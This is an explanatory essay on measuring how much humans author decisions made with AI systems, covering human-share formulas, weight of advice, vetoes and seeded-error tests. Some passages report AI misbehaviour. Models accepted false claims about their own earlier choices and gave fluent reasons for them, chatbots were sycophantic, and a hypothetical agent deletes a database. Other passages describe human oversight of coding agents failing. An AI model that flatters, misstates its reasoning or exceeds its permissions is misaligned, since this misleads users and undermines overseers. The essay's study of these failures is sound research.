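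These shares are the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only interrupt it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes much.

The person's share also depends on whether the aid is set to match their priorities. Suppose a person with a sensitivity of 1 is looking for defective parts with an aid whose sensitivity is 2.3. If the aid is set to weigh misses against false alarms as the person would, the person's predicted share is 12%. If its designers set it to catch nearly every defect, so that it also flags 65% of the good parts, the predicted share is 73%. The aid can distinguish good parts from defective ones equally well in both cases, but in the second its warnings are much less informative to someone who doesn't want to throw away good parts.

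*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full tank is empty. An alert is therefore correct 99.975% of the time, and even when the operator believes the tank still has milk in it, the chance that it is empty is 99.8%. Checking an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a full one costs about 5,040 shekels, but this happens very rarely. Always following the alert is therefore cheaper, and an operator who does so has a human share of 0.

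The researchers then asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager thought the operator was fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. Five people are too few to generalise from, but four of them blamed someone whose measured contribution was zero.

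It is less clear that the operator authored nothing. Someone who compared the consequences and decided always to obey the alert used their own judgment, but their score doesn't reflect it because the policy doesn't vary from one alert to the next. The hiring manager's requirements raise a related problem. They influence the AI system's ranking and so reach the outcome through Y, which the formula attributes entirely to the system. A manager who wrote excellent requirements and then always took the top name would score 0.

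### Sorting parts with a weak or a strong aid

Douer and Meyer tested the model's predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a quality inspector who accepted or rejected items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to have longer rectangles, but the ranges for defective and intact items overlapped. A light beside the rectangle showed an aid's classification, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

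The researchers controlled how good the students could be by changing how much the ranges overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student used a weak aid (sensitivity 1) and a strong aid (sensitivity 2.3) for 100 items each. The first 50 items with each aid were mainly for practice.

| Student's own sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity reached |
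|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicts the order correctly, and three of its four predictions are within 13 percentage points. The fourth is far too low: weak judges with the strong aid had a share nearly four times the prediction. Their joint sensitivity was 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by looking only at the light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability. Their extra share made the decisions worse, so a high human share should not be a goal in itself.

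When Douer and Meyer put the students' ratings of their own contribution on the same scale as the measured shares, the two were close. But conditions were favourable, because the students learned after every item whether they had been right, and the aid's advice was a light of one of two colours. A manager who reads five well-written reasons and hears nothing more about the rejected candidates has much less information for judging their own contribution.

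### A single past decision

An inquiry into one bad decision can't use the human share, because a single case has no distribution of outcomes. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that proves correct, and propose two measures for such cases.

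The first is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely something is: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own evidence alone, and one that combines the two correctly. The share is

D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the higher the person's share.

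In their worked example, one item in five is a "signal", which the person should accept. The system flags an item, and the chance that it is a signal is 72% based on that flag alone, but 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to 1% than to 72%, and the person's share comes to 79%, even though the system is generally the better judge.

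The second measure is how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected payoff of what the person did with that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^(payoff of chosen action) / e^(payoff of best action)

In the example, a correct answer is worth 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. Given an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting the item is worth 7.6 points on average and accepting it is worth −8.4. The person rejects it, and the item turns out to be a signal. The decision still scores the maximum of 1 because it was the best one available at the time.

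Both measures have weaknesses as evidence of authorship. The information measure assumes that the person combined the evidence correctly, so it shows how much weight their own evidence deserved rather than how much they gave it. Someone who ignored strong evidence of their own would get the same 79%. The reasonableness measure depends on the units used for the payoffs. In the example, accepting the item scores almost exactly 0, but it would score 0.2 if every payoff were a tenth as large. Douer and Meyer observe that scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 with the payoffs they used, but they don't justify the scale of those payoffs.

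### Coin tosses and coincidences

For long runs of decisions, the human share has two more serious faults.

A manager who decides every application by tossing a coin has a human share of 1. The AI system's recommendation doesn't help predict the toss, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as the manager's contribution. This follows from Douer and Meyer's assumption that there is no noise inside the combined system, which means that anything the system's variables leave unexplained must be due to the human. In practice people are tired, distracted or inconsistent, which raises their score. Some of the weak judges' 46% share with the strong aid may have been noise of this kind.

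The opposite fault is that a person can score low without having been influenced. Suppose a manager and an AI system each answer the same yes-or-no question about every applicant, and the true answer is "yes" for half of them. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The manager never sees the system's output.

- They agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.
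- An observer who knows the system's answer can therefore predict the manager's with 90.5% accuracy, which leaves 0.453 bits of uncertainty.
- The manager says "yes" half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and the human share is about 0.45.

The manager made every decision alone and still gets less than half of the credit. If both the manager and the AI were right 99% of the time, the manager's share would fall to 0.14. They agree because each tends to reach the right answer independently, but the formula can't distinguish this from one copying the other. This is the removal test's problem with overdetermination, spread over many cases.

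The formula also assumes a stable relationship between the person and the system. If a manager checks everything in January and nothing by December, the yearly average describes neither month. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly over time, which would at least reveal the change.

### Changing the recommendation

An experiment can distinguish between a manager copying a recommendation and happening to agree with it. If a researcher randomizes either the recommendation's content or whether the manager sees it, any systematic difference in the manager's choices must be due to the recommendation.

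*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides whether to release them on a signature or to require cash bail. A risk score based on the person's age and criminal history produces a recommendation, which the researchers calculated for every case but showed to the judge only in a random selection. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge had.

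The human share calculated from the published counts is 0.83 for cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, leaving an apparent 0.17 for the algorithm. For cases in which the judge had not seen it, the share should be 1 but is 0.91, so about half of the algorithm's apparent contribution was coincidence. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only a net 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen, and did not make the judge's decisions any more accurate.

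Randomly changing what the recommendation says is a stronger test, because it breaks the link between the recommendation and the truth. Wilson and colleagues did this in their hiring experiment, and participants' choices followed the recommendations closely whether their racial bias was moderate or extreme. Even some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were affected. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the proportion choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Changing which fund the chatbot promoted could therefore shift the proportion choosing the better fund by about 50 points.

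AI advice doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. On average they gave £25.80 after talking to an AI adviser, £28.30 after talking to a human one, and £30.40 with no advice. Differences of this size could easily be chance, though the data are only weak evidence for "no effect" over "some effect". The AI advisers suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, so they were not reticent. Comparing averages can also hide influence. If advice led generous people to give less and less generous people to give more by the same amount, the average would not change.

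The obvious experiment in a hiring department is to withhold the AI system's list for a random selection of posts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* calls for studies of this kind, comparing recruiters who work alone with recruiters who see the system's prediction, with or without a rationale linked to evidence in the application. It also recommends recording how long recruiters take and how often they correct the system.

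These experiments account for coincidental agreement with the recommendation, but not for random choices. A manager who decides by tossing a coin will not respond to the recommendation, and so will look completely independent. To test whether the manager's own judgment affects the decisions, the researcher would also have to change the applications, for example by removing a qualification, and see whether the manager's choices change.

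### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice have a measure that works for individual decisions, provided that the answer is a number and the person gives one before seeing the advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on how AI suggestions affect pathologists, it goes back to Harvey and Fischer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

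weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the manager gives a candidate 40 out of 100, sees that the AI system has given 70, and settles on 64. The manager has moved 24 of the 30 points between the two scores, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A manager who stayed at 40 would have a weight of 0, one who settled on 55 would have 0.5, and one who adopted the system's score would have 1. The weight is negative if the manager moves away from the system's score and above 1 if the manager goes past it.

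*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why the weight of advice is a better measure than how close the final answer is to the advice. If the advice is 70 and the manager's final score is 64, the manager may have started at 40 and been persuaded, or started at 63 and hardly moved. The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second. Measuring only closeness would treat the two cases alike, which is the same mistake that gives an independent manager a human share of 0.45.

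The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the manager starts at 40, the system says 42 and the manager ends at 45, the weight of advice is 2.5, although the estimate rose by only five. Researchers usually drop or trim such cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment that left out cases where the gap was under five units and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for advice from a personal AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts together gave 0.55 for the human expert (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71), so the choice of method can affect the result more than the choice of adviser.

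*Stuck on Suggestions* points out another difficulty, which arises when the person and the adviser have the same information. If the manager rereads an application that the AI system has also seen and notices a relevant job, the new score may move towards the system's even if the advice had no effect. A comparison group that rereads the application without seeing any advice would show how much movement to expect from rereading alone.

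Asking for an initial score also changes the process. In the hiring case, the manager has no opinion of the candidates before the list arrives, so there is no starting point from which to measure a change. A company could calculate the weight of advice if it required managers to score applications first, but those managers would do more of their own thinking than the manager in the original case.

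The weight measures how much the system influenced the manager's score, but not why. The manager may have moved because the system pointed out a qualification, which the manager then checked and found important. Another manager might have moved exactly as far out of habit. A weight of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that the manager authored only a fifth of the score.

### Swapping the person

The variation test can also replace the person entirely. For example, twenty managers could each choose from the same applications using the same AI system. If they appoint many different candidates, the outcome depends on who the manager is. If they all appoint the same one, any of the others would have made the same choice, and the individual manager's claim to have authored it looks weaker. But they may all have agreed because the candidate was obviously the best, so another group of managers has to decide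 without the AI system. The key measure is how much less the choices differ between managers when they use the system.

The broadest evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people in the United States ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give away and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final decision. Among those who did not use the chatbot, people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

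The gap narrowed even though the chatbot was sycophantic, tending to flatter people and agree with them. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the way the person was already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% of them predicted a wider gap. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more supportive, the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. So how far people converge depends partly on how a company sets up its system.

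People can converge without giving up their judgment. In the tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate, and people who learn the same facts should end up closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think information explains much of the effect, since choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. But they found no significant difference in convergence between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depend on personal preference, where it is harder to say what people were converging on. They also measured the distance between two groups' averages, which could shrink while the individuals within each group remained as different as before.

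Creative work shows a similar pattern. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that AI assistance improved individual pieces and saved effort, but that the pieces became more alike as more people used it. Incentives can change this. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which people wrote with an AI system. People rewarded for being original compared with their peers produced more varied writing than people rewarded for quality alone. Those rewarded for originality still used the AI system, but copied less of its text word for word. Swapping people would therefore give different results for the same writers and system, depending on what the writers were rewarded for. A company that judges its managers on how fast they fill posts should expect them to appoint more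 of the same candidates.

Noise inflates this measure too. Twenty managers who each tossed a coin would differ from one another at least as much as twenty managers with strong views about candidates. Giving each manager the same applications again a few months later would help distinguish the two groups, because a manager with a settled view would be more likely to choose the same person again than one who tossed a coin.

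## Whether the human could have said no

A veto is the power to stop a proposed outcome, but people use the word for at least four different things, and a company can check only one of them by reading its own rules. That check seems much easier than measuring how much a person influenced an outcome, which requires data from many decisions and often an experiment.

### Four kinds of veto

Formal authority is permission to reject. The hiring manager has it if the company lets managers turn down anyone on the AI system's list.

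Practical ability means having enough time and information to use that permission, and facing no penalty for saying no. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar requirements for people who oversee AI systems. They should know that they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, and see its confidence and limits at the moment of decision. Overriding it should also not harm their careers. If a company judges managers on how fast they fill posts, rejecting the first candidate counts against the manager even though the rules allow it.

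People can have very little time in which to say no. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues had four minutes for each round of five résumés, or less than 50 seconds per résumé. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which reduces their practical ability to say no but not their formal authority to do so.

Records can show how often people actually use an AI system's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* found that Jobindex recruiters skipped the AI system's list of candidates in 21,695 of 58,765 jobs, or 37%. They decided job by job, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. These recruiters can clearly work without the list, but skipping it isn't the same as assessing the candidates on it and rejecting them. A record of never saying no is also ambiguous, because a manager who has appointed the first-ranked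 candidate for three years may have read every application and agreed each time.

Finally, a manager may be ready to use the veto when there is good reason. If the job involves driving and the first candidate has no licence, a ready manager would notice and reject the candidate. Readiness requires practical ability, since nobody can act on a reason they can't see, but it doesn't require having used the veto before. A case where the recommendation was good can't show whether the manager was ready.

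In the original hiring case, the manager presumably had formal authority to say no and didn't use it. Practical ability depends on whether the manager could open the applications and had time to read them. The case gives no information about the manager's readiness to say no.

### Responsibility as having had a way to prevent the outcome

Some logicians who study collective decisions treat a veto as enough for responsibility. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point the agents act, and their combined actions determine the next point. Every path ends in either "yes" or "no". The definition of responsibility then has three steps:

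1. At an end point, the outcome there is already guaranteed.
2. At an earlier point, an agent can guarantee an outcome if it has an action that leads only to points where it can still guarantee that outcome, whatever the other agents do.
3. An agent is responsible for the final outcome if, at some point on the path actually taken, it could have guaranteed the opposite.

Their example is the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must simultaneously turn keys that are 12 feet apart. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it.

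A chain of approvals in a company has the same structure. Suppose Hanna gets the job only if the AI system shortlists her, the manager appoints her and a director doesn't cancel the appointment. If she gets it, the manager and the director are both responsible, and so is the AI system if it counts as an agent. Adding another person with a veto makes that person responsible too, and everyone else remains responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead the parties to blame one another.

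Holding a veto doesn't necessarily make someone an author of the decision. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it or pass it to a committee of three, who decide by majority vote. If the dean passes it on and the committee approves it, the dean is responsible because the dean could have rejected it. No single committee member is responsible, because none could guarantee either result alone, even though the committee's judgment settled the question.

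The definition also has an odd consequence for refusals, as in the clemency example. If the manager rejects Hanna, and the director could have cancelled her appointment anyway, the manager is not responsible, under this definition, for Hanna not getting the job. But rejecting her may be the clearest exercise of the manager's own judgment in the whole process.

A veto holder may also lack the knowledge to use the veto well. Suppose Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, hiding which is which, and Bob draws the short one. He could have drawn the long one, so he is responsible under the simple definition. Naumov and Tao find this unacceptable and follow earlier work in also requiring the agent to *know* which strategy would have prevented the outcome.

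This requirement excuses veto holders less often than one might expect. A manager who can't tell which applicants have forged their certificates still knows that hiring nobody would certainly keep forgers out. The manager would therefore be responsible for any forger who was hired, simply for not rejecting everyone. To avoid that result, the definition would also have to account for what is lost by refusing.

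### What a veto leaves to others

Someone with a veto chooses between a proposal and whatever happens without it. Suppose the manager would score Hanna at 60 out of 100, the best of the 200 applicants at 90, and an empty post at 40. If the choice is between Hanna and an empty post, the manager will appoint her, but would also have appointed anyone else who scored above 40. The manager sets a minimum score, and whoever makes the proposal decides which of the applicants above it gets the job. The more an empty post would hurt the company, the lower that minimum falls.

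A veto gives a person more control if they can see what a refusal would lead to. A manager who can see all five names, and knows that rejecting one brings up the next, can reject names until the preferred one comes up. This is close to an ordinary choice among the five, though the manager still can't choose any of the other 195 applicants.

Someone can hold a perfect veto over an action without being its author. In Frankfurt's example, Black stands ready to intervene in what Jones does but never has to. If Black could have forced Jones to do the opposite, then under the strategy definition Black is responsible and Jones is not, since only Black had a way to prevent the action. This is the wrong result for authorship, because the author is Jones.

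A defender of the veto test can reply that knowingly letting a proposal pass is itself a decision. Black watched Jones, was satisfied and chose to leave him alone. That seems right, but Black decided whether to interfere, while Jones decided what to do. Similarly, a manager who reads Hanna's application and lets her appointment stand has authored the judgment that she is good enough. They have authored the further judgment that she is *better than the others* only if they made that comparison.

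The reply also depends on the word "knowingly". The psychologist Gideon Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that in what he and Steven Shaw call cognitive surrender, the AI system makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Someone in that position could have vetoed the proposal but let it pass without deciding to.

### Giving up the veto in advance

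Suppose a manager is worried about favouring a friend who has applied for a job. The manager designs a work test, writes the marking scheme and sets up an AI system to mark the answers and send the top scorer an offer that nobody can cancel. The manager cannot say no to the top scorer, but set the standard for selecting that person and chose to make the offer final. This manager has a better claim to have authored the appointment than one who could have cancelled it but never looked at the test.

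Someone who thinks a veto is necessary can point out that the manager had one before starting the system. Naumov and Tao's definition requires a veto at only one point on the path. The example therefore shows that a person doesn't need a veto at the end of the process, but not that they can do without one altogether.

A human does not strictly need a veto to author a single decision. In the earlier example, software replaces the manager's choice whenever it differs from the AI system's. The manager who picked Hanna on her merits authored that decision, despite never having the power to keep her out of the job.

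When a person commits in advance, their share of the authorship depends on how much the commitment decides. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, often give up their veto over its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules letting it run some commands without asking, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

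A user who allows an agent to run one particular test command has made a specific decision, while a user who allows every command has decided to trust the agent. If the agent then deletes a database, the second user may well be to blame but did not author the decision to delete it.

### Whether people reject bad recommendations

A veto is *discriminating* if the person uses it more often on bad recommendations than on good ones. The useful figure is the difference between these two rejection rates, because the overall rate can't show whether the veto is discriminating. A manager who rejects half of all recommendations at random will stop half of the bad ones, but also half of the good ones.

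To calculate it, someone has to know which recommendations were bad. Researchers can arrange this with seeded errors, which are faulty AI recommendations inserted on purpose to see whether the person rejects them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, seeded errors in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven reasoning questions, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, and they did on roughly half of the questions. For each question, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants typed their own answers, so they were free to ignore the chatbot.

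The table shows how often participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its answer.

| Experiment and condition | Rejected accurate answers | Rejected faulty answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 7.3% | 20.2% | 12.9 |
| 2: no time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% | 5.7 |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 27.7% | −4.9 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 7.6 |
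| 3: reward and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 34.5 |

Participants followed 79.8% of the faulty answers in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three experiments. Not all of them were misled by the chatbot, because many people reach the same faulty answer unaided. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right. But those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, so it must have misled some people who would otherwise have answered correctly. This distinction matters less for judging a veto, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone will not stop it.

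Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they checked the AI's output.

The time limit made participants reject more answers, but they rejected accurate answers slightly more often than faulty ones. This change from the untimed group could be due to chance, and some of the apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time. In the pooled data, the proportion of faulty answers that participants rejected and corrected fell from about 18% without the limit to 6.2% with it.

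Rewards and feedback helped participants tell the chatbot's faulty answers from its accurate ones. Some participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty answers twice as often as the other participants did, and rejected accurate answers less often. They still followed more than half of the faulty answers. They got 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be faulty, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

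The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. If the feedback did, companies would struggle to copy it in hiring, because a manager never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Professional reviewers

Even professionals working in their own field may rarely overrule an AI system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis still differed in 104 of those 499 cases (20.8%), and it was right in only 33 of the 104.

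The AI system was usually right when the clinicians disagreed with it, so their veto may have blocked more good advice than bad. But they were clearly more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. The published counts show that they accepted 16 wrong recommendations and rejected at least 33 others, which means they rejected at least two-thirds of the wrong recommendations and at most 16% of the right ones.

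These figures cover only cases where the clinician had already reached a different diagnosis, which probably made it easier to reject the recommendation. Professors rejected 34% of the recommendations they had initially disagreed with, compared with 16% for senior trainees and 20% for junior trainees. Only 17% of the junior trainees' rejections ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with about 42% of the professors' and 47% of the senior trainees'.

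Experts can also reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners checking the oesophagus for disease disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases.

A professional who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have made the same mistake independently rather than rubber-stamped it, meaning approved it without assessment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw an AI system's suggestions during some simulated consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%). In other consultations, the system ran without showing doctors its suggestions, and they still made the same mistake as the system in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant,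 so much of the agreement may have been due to doctors independently making the same mistakes as the system.

How often people reject AI recommendations varies widely between settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode them. But people who override often can still miss the worst recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

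### Permission requests and seeded errors

People who use coding agents face far more requests for approval than doctors or hiring managers do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission to take actions such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan gives users something to disagree with, whereas most individual commands are probably harmless. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users or inattentive ones.

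Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of requests, so if the two groups are comparable, testers that far into a session were barely more likely to block a dangerous command than an ordinary request.

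The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated check to replace most of these requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands and may well be the safer veto, though no human exercises it.

A company could run a similar test on its hiring managers. It would invent an applicant who lacks a required qualification, have the AI system rank them first with a persuasive reason, and record whether the manager objects. The manager must not know which recommendations contain planted errors, and those errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. The company also needs to know how often the manager rejects good candidates, and it has to stop the hiring process if the manager misses the error. One test shows little about an individual, and even a manager who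 catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%.

In war, nobody can undo a missed error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces using the AI-enabled Maven Smart System struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the US-Israeli attack on Iran that began in February 2026. That is about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, and they may have approved some before the war, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

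One strike hit a primary school in Minab, where a UN mission counted 157 deaths. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The article also says that the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry. If a human did make the final decision, that person had the formal authority to refuse, but it is not known whether they had the time and information to recognise the site as a school.

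Seeded errors can't detect every way in which an AI system takes over a decision. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, biased recommendations swayed participants, but the candidates were about equally good, so a careful reviewer should have rejected hardly any single recommendation. A manager could catch every unqualified candidate and still let the AI system decide which qualified candidate gets the job.

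## Whether the human understood the reasons

A manager can reject an unqualified candidate knowing only what disqualifies them, but choosing between qualified candidates takes a rationale, meaning the considerations that favour the chosen option over its rivals. A joint decision can involve three different rationales, which may have little in common.

### Three rationales

Suppose the company needs someone to lead its customer support team. The AI system ranks Hanna first and writes beside her name that she has managed twelve people. But her score rose because her application resembles those of people the company hired before. The manager appoints her because the support team keeps losing staff, and hardly anyone left the team Hanna used to run.

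The written reason may be a poor guide to what drove the ranking, because a language model can give reasons for a choice it did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two AI-written responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one and asked what made it stronger. Nine models almost always pointed out that this was false. The other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then accepted the claim that it had preferred that response and praised it as focused, clear and relevant.

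Disagreeing with the models had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. These are older models, and newer ones may switch less often. But a manager who questions a ranking could get an equally fluent argument for someone else from the model.

Authorship can't reasonably require the manager to know what drove the ranking. A manager who appoints someone on a colleague's advice doesn't need to know what the colleague was thinking. Knowing exactly how the ranking works isn't enough for authorship either, since an engineer can know this without having chosen anyone. What drove the ranking still matters if it is something the manager would refuse to hire on, such as a postcode, because the manager is then mistaken about what a high rank is evidence of.

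Understanding the written reason isn't necessary for authorship either. The manager could ignore everything the system wrote, read the five applications and choose Hanna for her record of keeping staff.

That leaves the manager's own reasons, which must be reasons for preferring Hanna to the other four. "The system is usually right" is a reason to follow the ranking, whoever came first. A manager who acts on it has authored a policy of deferring, like the control-room operator who always obeys the alert, but not the judgment that Hanna is the best candidate.

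The human's reasons can come from the AI system. People often adopt each other's reasons, and a manager who had never thought about staff turnover until the AI system mentioned it may come to care about it a great deal. But the manager needs to have assessed the reason and be willing to drop it if it proves false or applies equally to another candidate.

People can also accept a recommendation while rejecting the reasons given for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, wrote advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. One chatbot recommended the party because going would show care for the friend, and another because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The 121 participants chose which of three chatbots they would want to ask. Their most common choice, at 40%, was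 one that argued from values they held but recommended the option those values had seemed to count against. This measures which chatbots people prefer, not how well they understood the advice, but the participants were evidently not just looking for a chatbot that agreed with them.

### Levels of understanding

The manager could understand the point about staff turnover more or less well. Four questions would bring out the differences.

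| Level | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the reason | Why Hanna? | "Hardly anyone left her last team." |
| Knowing what would reverse the choice | What would have changed your mind? | "Finding out that the team had only existed for three months." |
| Applying the reason to a new case | What about an applicant whose team never lost anyone, at a firm that paid double the usual wage? | "I'd give less credit for that, because the pay may explain it." |
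| Endorsing the reason | Should turnover count for this much? | "Yes. We spend more on replacing people than on anything else I could fix." |

A person can repeat a reason the AI system has written on the screen without understanding it. Authorship probably requires at least that the person can say what would reverse the choice, because a reason that no fact could defeat isn't guiding the choice. Applying the reason to a new case is good evidence of understanding, but it seems too much to require, since someone can have a sound reason for one appointment without having worked out where else it applies.

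Endorsement is separate from the other levels. Suppose the company orders the manager to appoint the cheapest qualified candidate. The manager may be able to explain the rule, say what would change its result and apply it to any new applicant, and still think it foolish. The judgment that settled the appointment belongs to whoever made the rule. Someone else might sincerely endorse a reason they can only repeat, which is closer to approving a decision than to making one.

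### The precedent of consent to treatment

Doctors and courts face a similar problem when a patient agrees to an operation but may not be able to decide about it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, people are unable to make a decision for themselves if they cannot do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
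- use or weigh it as part of making the decision
- communicate the decision.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Retaining it briefly can be enough. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call the test "functional" because it concerns the decision-making process. According to the notes, the requirement to communicate should exclude very few people, since a patient who can only blink an eye to mean "yes" or "no" meets it.

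For the hiring manager, the relevant information would include what the job needs, how the five candidates differ and what would happen if the post stayed empty. The manager has to understand this information, remember it long enough to compare the candidates, weigh it, and communicate the decision by clicking "appoint". The click may be the only one of these four steps that appears in the company's records.

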